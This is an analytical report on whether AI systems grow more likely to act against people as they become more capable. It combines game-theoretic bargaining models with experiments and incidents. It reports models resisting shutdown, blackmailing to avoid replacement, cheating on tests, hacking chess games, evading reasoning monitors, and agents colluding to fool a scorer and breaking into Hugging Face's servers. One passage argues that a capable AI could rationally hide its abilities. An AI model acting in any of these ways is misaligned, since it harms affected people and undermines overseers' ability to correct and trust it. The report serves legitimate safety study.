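No settlement is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the damage war would do to both sides combined. Here the gap is 0.4 and the combined damage is 0.2. Had the estimates differed by only 0.15, a settlement would still have been possible. The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree and still settle, because each would give up more to avoid fighting.

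Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information ought to agree on each side's chance of winning, so the puzzle is why they don't share what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army, but the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese claim to be stronger than they thought, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI that knew of a flaw in the software running a power grid would have the same difficulty, since people would fix the flaw as soon as the AI revealed it.

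Goldstein expects estimates of an AI's strength to be unusually poor. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and developers can't read a model's plans from its parameters. METR's difficulty in measuring models with time horizons above 16 hours supports his expectation.

Goldstein acknowledges that poor estimates need not conflict, because both sides could be equally unsure. But he adds that AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may assume machines will always be docile and so treat victory as certain. If Provine's confidence that humans would win is misplaced, it is a cause of war in this model, because people who share it will offer the machines too little.

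An AI could try to correct the mistake by demonstrating what it can do, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) identifies a reason for it to hide its abilities instead. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI can keep running only by looking weaker than it is. When hiding is easy and tests often miss it, this applies even to an AI that cares about people. Concealment then wouldn't be evidence of bad intentions, and a rule that halted every system above a certain level of capability would undermine the tests it relied on.

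### A promise that the stronger side wouldn't keep

Even if both sides agree on each side's chance of winning, they may fight because those chances are about to change. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and each period is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before. The whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Each side loses 1 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize for good. Humans have a 0.4 chance of winning now, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period on.

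Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to humans. Once their chance of winning falls to 0.1, fighting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the AI can leave them nothing without giving them a reason to resist. If they wait, the most they can get is this period's entire yield of 1, so they do better to attack now.

War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting settlement would. War gives the AI 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it instead gave humans 0.4 of the yield forever, it would have 6 and they would have 4. The AI would willingly promise this today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise in the next period, and humans know this in advance.

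The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the humans' chance fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in four steps, through 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17. The AI could then avoid war by giving humans between 0.7 and 0.95 of the yield in each of the first four periods, because no single drop would be too large for one period's share to offset. Humans would get nothing from the fifth period on. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, surprise attacks, and wars over things that themselves bring power, such as high ground.

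Goldstein expects the shifts to be large and fast. Developers keep improving models with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He compares the danger with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a change in the balance of power. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out AI systems that improve themselves.

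Some of the most likely disputes would be about changes that shift power between humans and machines. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it will be in a stronger position the next time the two sides bargain, while accepting an off switch would leave it in a weaker one. Because each concession changes their bargaining power, even a fair compromise may not last.

In this example the humans strike first. Their attack might be fairly mild, at least early on, if they only had to halt a development programme. Mohseni's model gives humans that option. In a worked example, they halt in 65% of the situations tested when the AI doesn't care about them at all, even though an enforceable promise would have left both sides better off. The figure rises to 86% when the AI cares about them moderately, because a more caring AI gives them a better deal now, so they have more to lose by letting development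 continue. It falls to zero only when the AI's alignment is nearly perfect. These percentages are shares of a grid of hypothetical situations and aren't forecasts, but they show that a little more alignment doesn't always make humans less of a threat to the AI.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

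With the original prize of 1, suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the AI would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if humans did. The AI needs at least 0.65 to give up its chance of a surprise attack, but humans who could strike first would leave it at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, and notes that even in July 1914 European leaders didn't reason so starkly. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by leaving less room for a deal.

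Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib nevertheless treat something like the gunslingers' problem as the default between humanity and a misaligned AI of moderate power. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

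One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that can sell its work and keep the proceeds has something to lose from a war, and so do its customers. If peace brought each side more than an extra 2,000 in trade over time, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace still wouldn't be guaranteed, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well.

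This seems a sensible way to make war less attractive. But property is a source of power, so letting an AI accumulate it could cause the kind of shift that Goldstein warns against, and the numbers don't account for this risk. Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

### Limits on a war

Goldstein's third reason is about how a war would be fought. Each side might prefer a limited war to a total one, but only if it expected the other to hold back too. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by settling on obvious stopping places, or focal points, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They can do this without discussion because each side can guess what the other will notice.

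Many of these limits depend on symmetry. An army may spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people might be unable to offer it the same restraint. Its data centres might also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster.

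This is a good reason to expect a war to be worse, but a poor reason to think war is more likely. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war harms both sides more, which widens the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. Fearon also points out that weapons which make total defeat more likely can make war less attractive to everyone. The lack of focal points would do more harm once a small fight had begun, because neither side would know where the other meant to stop.

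### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett of the AI startup Mechanize thinks compromise is the more likely outcome. He accepts that AI systems may have different goals from people, but he expects the two sides to trade and negotiate, because they would usually lose more in a war than in a settlement. He sees no good reason to think that the standard causes of war will apply between humans and AI. He has still put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century.

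Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. It might be able to get almost everything it wants while leaving them a small share of a much richer world.

The power-shift example seems to be the main difficulty for the first part of this argument. Rational sides that understand each other and feel no hatred can still go to war if the odds change faster than they can compensate for. Barnett would have to show either that the change will be slow or that the AI will have some way to bind itself. The second part is about the terms of peace, and people get very little under the bargaining model. If an AI is certain to win, the most it will leave them is an amount equal to its own losses from a war.

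### A peaceful bargain can be a bad one

People might accept a poor deal with an AI because refusing would be worse, and still wish the AI had never existed. Mohseni therefore compares peace to the world before AI rather than to war.

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a benefit of 1 − e^(−*sx*) from a share *x*, where *s* is the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of their resources. Each extra bit of resources helps them less than the previous bit. Before AI, they had everything (*x* = 1) at ordinary productivity (*s* = 1), so their benefit was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they get the same benefit when *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before.

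An AI that doesn't care about people will share its output with them only because of what they can give it or do to it. Mohseni proves that it will leave them less than 1 − θ + γ of its full output, where θ, the AI's independence, is the fraction of that output it could produce without them, and γ is the damage they could do in a conflict, as a fraction of the same output.

Suppose *s* = 3, so that humans need a third of the resources, and suppose the AI can produce 80% of its full output alone and people can't damage it. It will then leave them less than 0.2 of the resources, which gives them a benefit of at most 0.45. If a breakdown in relations would halve the benefit they had before AI, to about 0.32, they would accept any share above about 0.13, provided that this is enough to keep them working. Any deal would therefore give them a share between 0.13 and 0.2. Both sides would prefer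 any such deal to a breakdown, but humans would still be worse off than they were before AI.

The retaliation Zador describes could save people. If they could also do damage worth 0.2 of the AI's output, the AI would leave them up to 0.4, which is more than the third they need. But the AI would then be sharing its output partly to avoid harm, and it would be better off in a world without people.

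Even when humans have something to offer, an AI that is a strong bargainer can keep nearly all the gains from cooperation. On Mohseni's illustrative path, where *s* is again 3, trade stops leaving humans better off when the AI's independence reaches about 34%, although a good deal remains possible until it reaches 67%.

Several of the premises that turn this into a prediction are assumptions, as Mohseni says openly:

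| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| An AI that doesn't care about people leaves them less than 1 − θ + γ | Derived |
| Greater capability doesn't change that limit if θ and γ stay the same | Derived |
| AI needs people less as it becomes more capable | Assumed |
| The damage people can do shrinks relative to what the AI produces | Assumed |
| The AI's bargaining power grows, and so does what people lose if relations break down | Assumed |
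| The AI's appetite for resources keeps outgrowing people's | Assumed; needed for the claim that its alignment must become almost perfect |

The second row bears on Provine's conclusion. Competence alone doesn't worsen the terms people can get. An extremely capable AI that depended on human engineers and power stations would still have to pay for them. The terms worsen if competence also lets the AI do without people. That is plausible, but it could happen slowly or incompletely, for example if new jobs that only humans can do keep appearing.

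The share of 1/*s* also depends on the formula chosen for human benefit, and it can be very small. If AI made people's resources a hundred times as productive, they would need only 1% to match their old standard of living, and an AI that was 98% independent could still leave them that much. This is Barnett's rich world. Food, land and energy complicate this, because technology can reduce how much of them a person needs only up to a point.

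Mohseni accepts two parts of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when it stops cooperating. And satisfying people who care only about consumption may take few resources if the AI's goals are limited. But people may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and extra goods might not make up for losing it. An AI would then need to care about people enough to accept correction, however rich everyone had become.

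### Loss without a fight

The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without any war against the animals. Mohseni gives this as an example of what can happen to a partner that is no longer useful.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about people in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Mohseni describes it, they argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Employers need workers who can afford to eat, and governments need taxpayers. Automation would remove those needs one at a time. A government that raised its money from automated companies could ignore its citizens more easily, much as states that depend little on their citizens' taxes already tend to be less accountable to them.

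People could lose most of their influence even if no machine resists correction or has a goal of its own. Each company that replaces a worker with a machine might be making an ordinary business decision. Under the definition used here, that would be peaceful displacement rather than a clash, so it could happen even if Provine is right that no clash is coming.

They might not all lose it at the same time. Mohseni considers a case where 5% of the population controls the chips and data centres that AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until the machines are about 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned with them when it is only half independent. The gap comes partly from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both,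 it would need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares in the companies that replace them, and pass laws while governments still depend on them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, if humans and machines accepted the same laws. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws after people have lost their leverage. An AI enforcer would keep people safe only if it cared about them or couldn't break the rules.

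Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and electricity they use still requires people. A time horizon doesn't measure this reliance on people. A model could complete month-long programming tasks and still stop working within days if nobody repaired the cooling system.

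## Tests of whether more capable models act against people more often

People need to fight or bargain with a machine only if it acts on a goal that conflicts with theirs. Researchers have tried to measure how often current models act against people's wishes, mostly by putting them in simulated offices and computer systems and watching for unauthorised actions. A higher rate in a newer model doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more inclined to misbehave, because the rate also depends on what the model is able to do.

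Suppose a model is able to do a certain kind of harm in 20% of test runs, and does it in 30% of those. Testers will record harm in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all runs. If its successor is able to do the harm in 80% of runs and still does it in 30% of those, they will record 24%, four times the old rate, even though the successor is no more inclined to do harm when it can. If the successor instead does the harm in only 7.5% of the runs where it can, they will record 6% again, so the recorded rate can stay flat even when behaviour improves a lot.

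People who might get hurt have reason to worry about the 24%, but the dispute over Provine's conclusion is mainly about whether the 30% rises as machines become more competent.

Testers can measure ability separately by telling a model to do the harmful thing and seeing whether it succeeds. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, takes this approach, testing when agents scheme of their own accord and, separately, whether they can carry out a scheme when given guidance. Testers can instead count attempts, whether or not they succeed. This method is also imperfect, because noticing an opportunity takes ability and a weak model may miss it.

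### Models that kept working through a shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, first reported its shutdown experiment in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design and results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

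This appears to confirm that more capable models resist people more, though some of the gap between strong and weak models may be a gap in ability. The score counts only successes, so a weaker model that tried to stay on and failed would look as obedient as one that never tried.

Instructions also had a large effect on the results. When Palisade's researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they specified that it should shut down even in the middle of a task, but fell to 2% when they said that shutting down took priority over any other instruction. All three models were among the most capable, so the spread from 0% to 72% probably has more to do with how their developers trained them than with competence.

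Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, looked for a simpler explanation. They belong to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. They rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its written reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it had reasoned that it needed to finish its maths, or at least not lose its answers. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown, and hadn't said which mattered more. So they changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

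| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned about the shutdown | Runs in which it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came only after it finished the maths | 100% |

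In each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including harmless steps such as handing in the answers early. Their method therefore counts a lot of behaviour that isn't resistance, though it avoids the problem with Palisade's, which can miss resistance when a model isn't capable enough to avoid shutdown.

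Gemini also seems to have treated the shutdown message as possibly part of the challenge. Among the runs in which it didn't comply, it raised that possibility in 33% of those without advance warning and 89% of those with it. A member of the team compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

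Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment provides little evidence about whether models prefer to survive. They don't rule out a mild preference, and they don't claim that their wording would work in every case. They see the results more as a sign that unclear instructions risk causing accidents than as a sign that models have aims of their own.

A reader who commented on their post thought they had missed the point. In his view, a model that stays on to finish its maths is doing exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot. He expected this reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, until adding an instruction no longer solves the problem.

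One of the investigators replied that it matters a lot where the goal comes from. A model that adopts whatever goal its instructions contain is "a powerful and dangerous tool", and its users can add a rule that overrides the goal, whereas a model that keeps the same goal in every setting is "a dangerous agent in its own right". The reader answered that the danger would be much the same if a model concluded in each new session that staying on was useful.

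The reader seems right about what the experiment shows. Palisade's researchers also don't claim that the models had a drive to survive, and they attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task. But the investigator is right that the remedy worked. In terms of the coffee example, the instruction acted as a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of finishing a maths quiz. Thorstad adds that nothing in the quiz could have caused serious harm, so it doesn't test whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe. A better test of the role of competence would give successive generations of models the same clear instruction and increasingly important tasks.

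### Blackmail with no conflict of goals

Another reader objected that unfinished tasks can't explain Anthropic's blackmail experiment, part of its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement. In another version, Anthropic's researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement shared its goals. The only reason for replacing it was better performance. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to the passage the reader quotes under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post.

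This is better evidence of self-preservation than the maths quiz, though the models' written reasoning varied. Sometimes a model wrote that it had been good for the company, so replacing it must be bad. At other times it wrote that the new model might not really have the same aims, that the executive couldn't be trusted because of the affair, or simply that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up, and they suspected a combination.

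This version of the experiment does not rule out Boudry's explanation that the model was continuing a story. The researchers removed the conflict of goals but kept the affair and the threat of replacement, so a reader of thrillers could still predict what happens next.

### The chimp and the horse

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) think that much of this research repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In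 the same way, the trainer of a horse called Clever Hans had unknowingly signalled when it should stop tapping out the answer to a sum.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They argue that researchers rely on anecdotes, often run no control condition, haven't said clearly what would count as scheming, and describe models in terms meant for human minds.

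In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, though people who repeat the anecdote tend to leave this out.

A study of chess shows how a loose definition can distort a comparison between models. The study reported that models often hacked the game when they faced a stronger opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek's R1. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The model might just have been playing badly, so this definition would count some weak play as hacking.

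The complaint about control conditions applies to the shutdown experiment. A model told both to solve every problem and to switch itself off has conflicting instructions and may follow either. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better. If that model also wavers between the desserts, wavering over the shutdown is no sign of a wish to survive.

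Summerfield and colleagues are also unimpressed by the blackmail result. They compare a model in this kind of scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show how he behaves at home. The experimenters themselves say that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

Boudry points out that role-play can still do harm if the agent has access to real email. But the comparison with an actor seems largely correct as a criticism of what the experiments show about models' propensity to misbehave. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, the result shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere or whether a more capable model would do it more often.

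Summerfield and colleagues accept that training with a badly specified reward can produce unwanted aims, that models can copy schemes from human writing, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody asked for. They don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. A Palisade researcher accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that it matters how long a team searched for a prompt that produced bad behaviour, but says Palisade found the shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried.

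### An experiment with controls

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, gave the fullest response to the criticism in *Propensity Inference*. They published their analysis plan in advance, then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant picks out the messages a chief executive needs to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers recorded whether the assistant suppressed that message.

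The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model that misbehaves to get something. These included whether the model had a goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's, whether the model faced replacement, whether a person would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would work. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant material, were unrelated to what a model might gain.

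Misbehaviour was rare. The first versions of the tests typically produced none, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This method can exaggerate the effect of a scenario's features. Suppose a team adjusts a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall, but it might have fallen after any change, because the team stopped adjusting when the rate happened to be high. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

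They measured effects in odds, the number of runs with misbehaviour for every run without it. A rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 2% of runs roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%. This lets them compare a model that rarely misbehaves with one that often does.

The strategic features explained slightly over half of what the 12 features could explain, and the share was between 30% and 70% in most models. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 at the bottom to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at the top. If competence makes models more calculating, the strategic features should matter more in the higher groups. The researchers found no clear trend in either direction.

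One strategic feature, a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, did seem to increase misbehaviour more in the more capable groups of models. The effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Much of it came from a setting in which a user told an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often hadn't sent the email because they were asking the user for clarification. That counts as failing to follow an instruction, but it's hardly acting against the user.

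Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had only a small effect on how often the models misbehaved. This counts somewhat against the idea that current models misbehave as a means to an end. The coffee robot would leave its off switch alone if disabling it made no difference to fetching the coffee. The models seem to respond more to the prominent parts of a story, such as an open conflict, than to the consequences of their actions. But the evidence isn't strong, because the researchers described conflicts and threats at length and were subtler about whether misbehaving would work, so the models may have missed it.

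The study measures how much each feature changes a model's behaviour, not how often the model misbehaves overall, so it can't rule out that more capable models misbehave more. Some of the models, most often the recent Claude models, also wrote that they were probably in a test, and may have behaved differently for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues say their work provides no direct evidence on whether instrumental convergence is true.

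### Consistent errors and random ones

A capable model can also do damage without pursuing any goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail more consistently as they become more capable. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. For example, one kitchen scale might always read 50 grams too heavy, while another reads 50 grams too heavy half the time and 50 grams too light the other half. The average squared error is 2,500 for both, but it is all bias for the first scale and all variance for the second. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first scale scores 0 and the second scores 1. A machine that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be like the first scale.

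Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family programming tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or increased with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

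Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is likely to cause something like industrial accidents and less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In this report's terms, that would mean fewer clashes than power-seeking theory predicts, but not necessarily less damage.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise even when both the consistent and random parts of the error fall. Suppose a smaller model has an error of 40, half of it due to variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, 80% of it due to variance. The consistent part falls from 20 to 2 and the random part from 20 to 8, so the larger model is far more reliable despite being more incoherent.

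A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing. They point out that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could dominate the errors of capable models, because other sources of error shrink as models improve. This is close to Russell's worry about systems that maximise clicks. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks may be an example, since a model trained to get high scores can pursue them quite consistently.

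Their experiments also suggest that a model's errors become less random when it checks its work. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But an agent usually can't do this with actions in the real world because it can't, for example, take back an email to try other versions.

### Newer models against older ones

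The most direct way to answer the question is to give old and new models the same test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) started models partway through a misaligned course of action and recorded how often they continued it. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku only about 58%.

A model's release date predicted its behaviour better than its size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a larger and slightly older model that avoided continuing earlier misconduct only about 76% of the time. The researchers think Haiku's more recent safety training is the likely reason. Competence and safety training have both increased over the years, so comparing only the newest models with the oldest can't show which of the two changed the behaviour. Comparing models of different sizes from the same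 period helps to separate them, and here the less capable model behaved better. The models were worse at admitting the earlier misconduct than at stopping it. Claude 4.5 Opus pointed it out in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in under 10%.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested agents in two scenarios that tempt a model to break rules to be helpful, and found misaligned behaviour in 22% to 98% of runs. Eight of the ten model variants exceeded 65%. Capable models such as Gemini 3 Flash were reported to be especially likely to choose roundabout methods that concealed the violation, which is some evidence that competence makes misconduct more sophisticated. But some families of models behaved in opposite ways in the two scenarios. If competence had a strong effect of its own, the models' ranking should have been more stable.

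Cheating on tests provides a series of models from one company. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports figures from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models had to find a hidden piece of text by following set rules:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
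| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The three OpenAI models show no upward trend in cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14%, give or take about 3 points), so the differences between the three could easily be chance. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model in METR's own set-up. Both results could be right, since the two organisations used different tasks and prompts. A stronger model may also cheat less because it can solve more tasks honestly, even if it is just as likely to cheat on the tasks it can't solve.

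### Teaching models to behave

Developers can also use capable models to reduce misbehaviour in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in another model, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving that model's general abilities.

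The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark they hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the automated researchers ideas from experienced human researchers at the start didn't improve the results.

If this holds up, growing competence could make models less inclined to act against people even as it makes them more able to, because better models would help train better-behaved ones. However, as the word "well-characterized" in the title indicates, the method only works on failures that somebody has already noticed and learned to measure. Deception qualifies when it shows up in a benchmark, but a model that behaved well in every test and badly elsewhere would give the automated researchers nothing to correct. The test on an unused benchmark reduces this worry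 but does not remove it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

The newest comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, is also the most confusing. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and describes it as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, relays OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

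Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems rely on.)

But Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success in tests on real software and hardware rose 4.5-fold on easy challenges, from 14% to 63%, and doubled on medium ones, from 15% to 30%. If ability in AISI's simulation rose by similar factors, Astra would carry out 2 to 4.5 times as many attacks as Sol even if it were no more inclined to attack. Irregular's tasks differ from AISI's, so this calculation can't settle whether Astra is also more inclined to attack, but it does show that more frequent attacks aren't enough evidence that it is.

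OpenAI's figure is easier to interpret. If a more capable model never exceeds its authority, lack of skill can't be the reason, so its propensity to do so must have fallen in that test. The test is OpenAI's own, though, and developers naturally train against the failures they know how to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning. That finding concerns ability, since it comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI still found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

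Both results can be true if a model's propensity to act against people depends on the situation. The shutdown and cheating results also suggest that it does, since changing the wording or the tester altered the rate more than a new generation of models did. Current tests therefore don't show that models generally become more inclined to act against people as they become more capable. They don't show the opposite either, because the encouraging results come mostly from tests for failures that developers already knew about.

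## What AI agents did to real computer systems in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI thought it had sealed them off from those computers. Because these were another company's working systems, the break-in is harder to explain as a model playing a part than similar behavior in a simulated office would be.

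On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did and why. The three had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI didn't pay for their investigation, but it set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential details.

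### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

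Many of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had no solution, and OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them. An agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were downloading software through the same internal service, and that it could leave messages there. It posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

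Provine had wondered what command structure a team of machines would need, and these agents developed one in less than a week. An agent with a large computing budget took over the founder's notes and became the main organiser, handing out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers, claimed pieces of work, or vetoed risky steps. But one agent proposed a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

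### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the calculated flags, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

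About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this search. They were looking on the company's servers for clues about the scorer or records of earlier attempts at the test. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied private data and four private code repositories.

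Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
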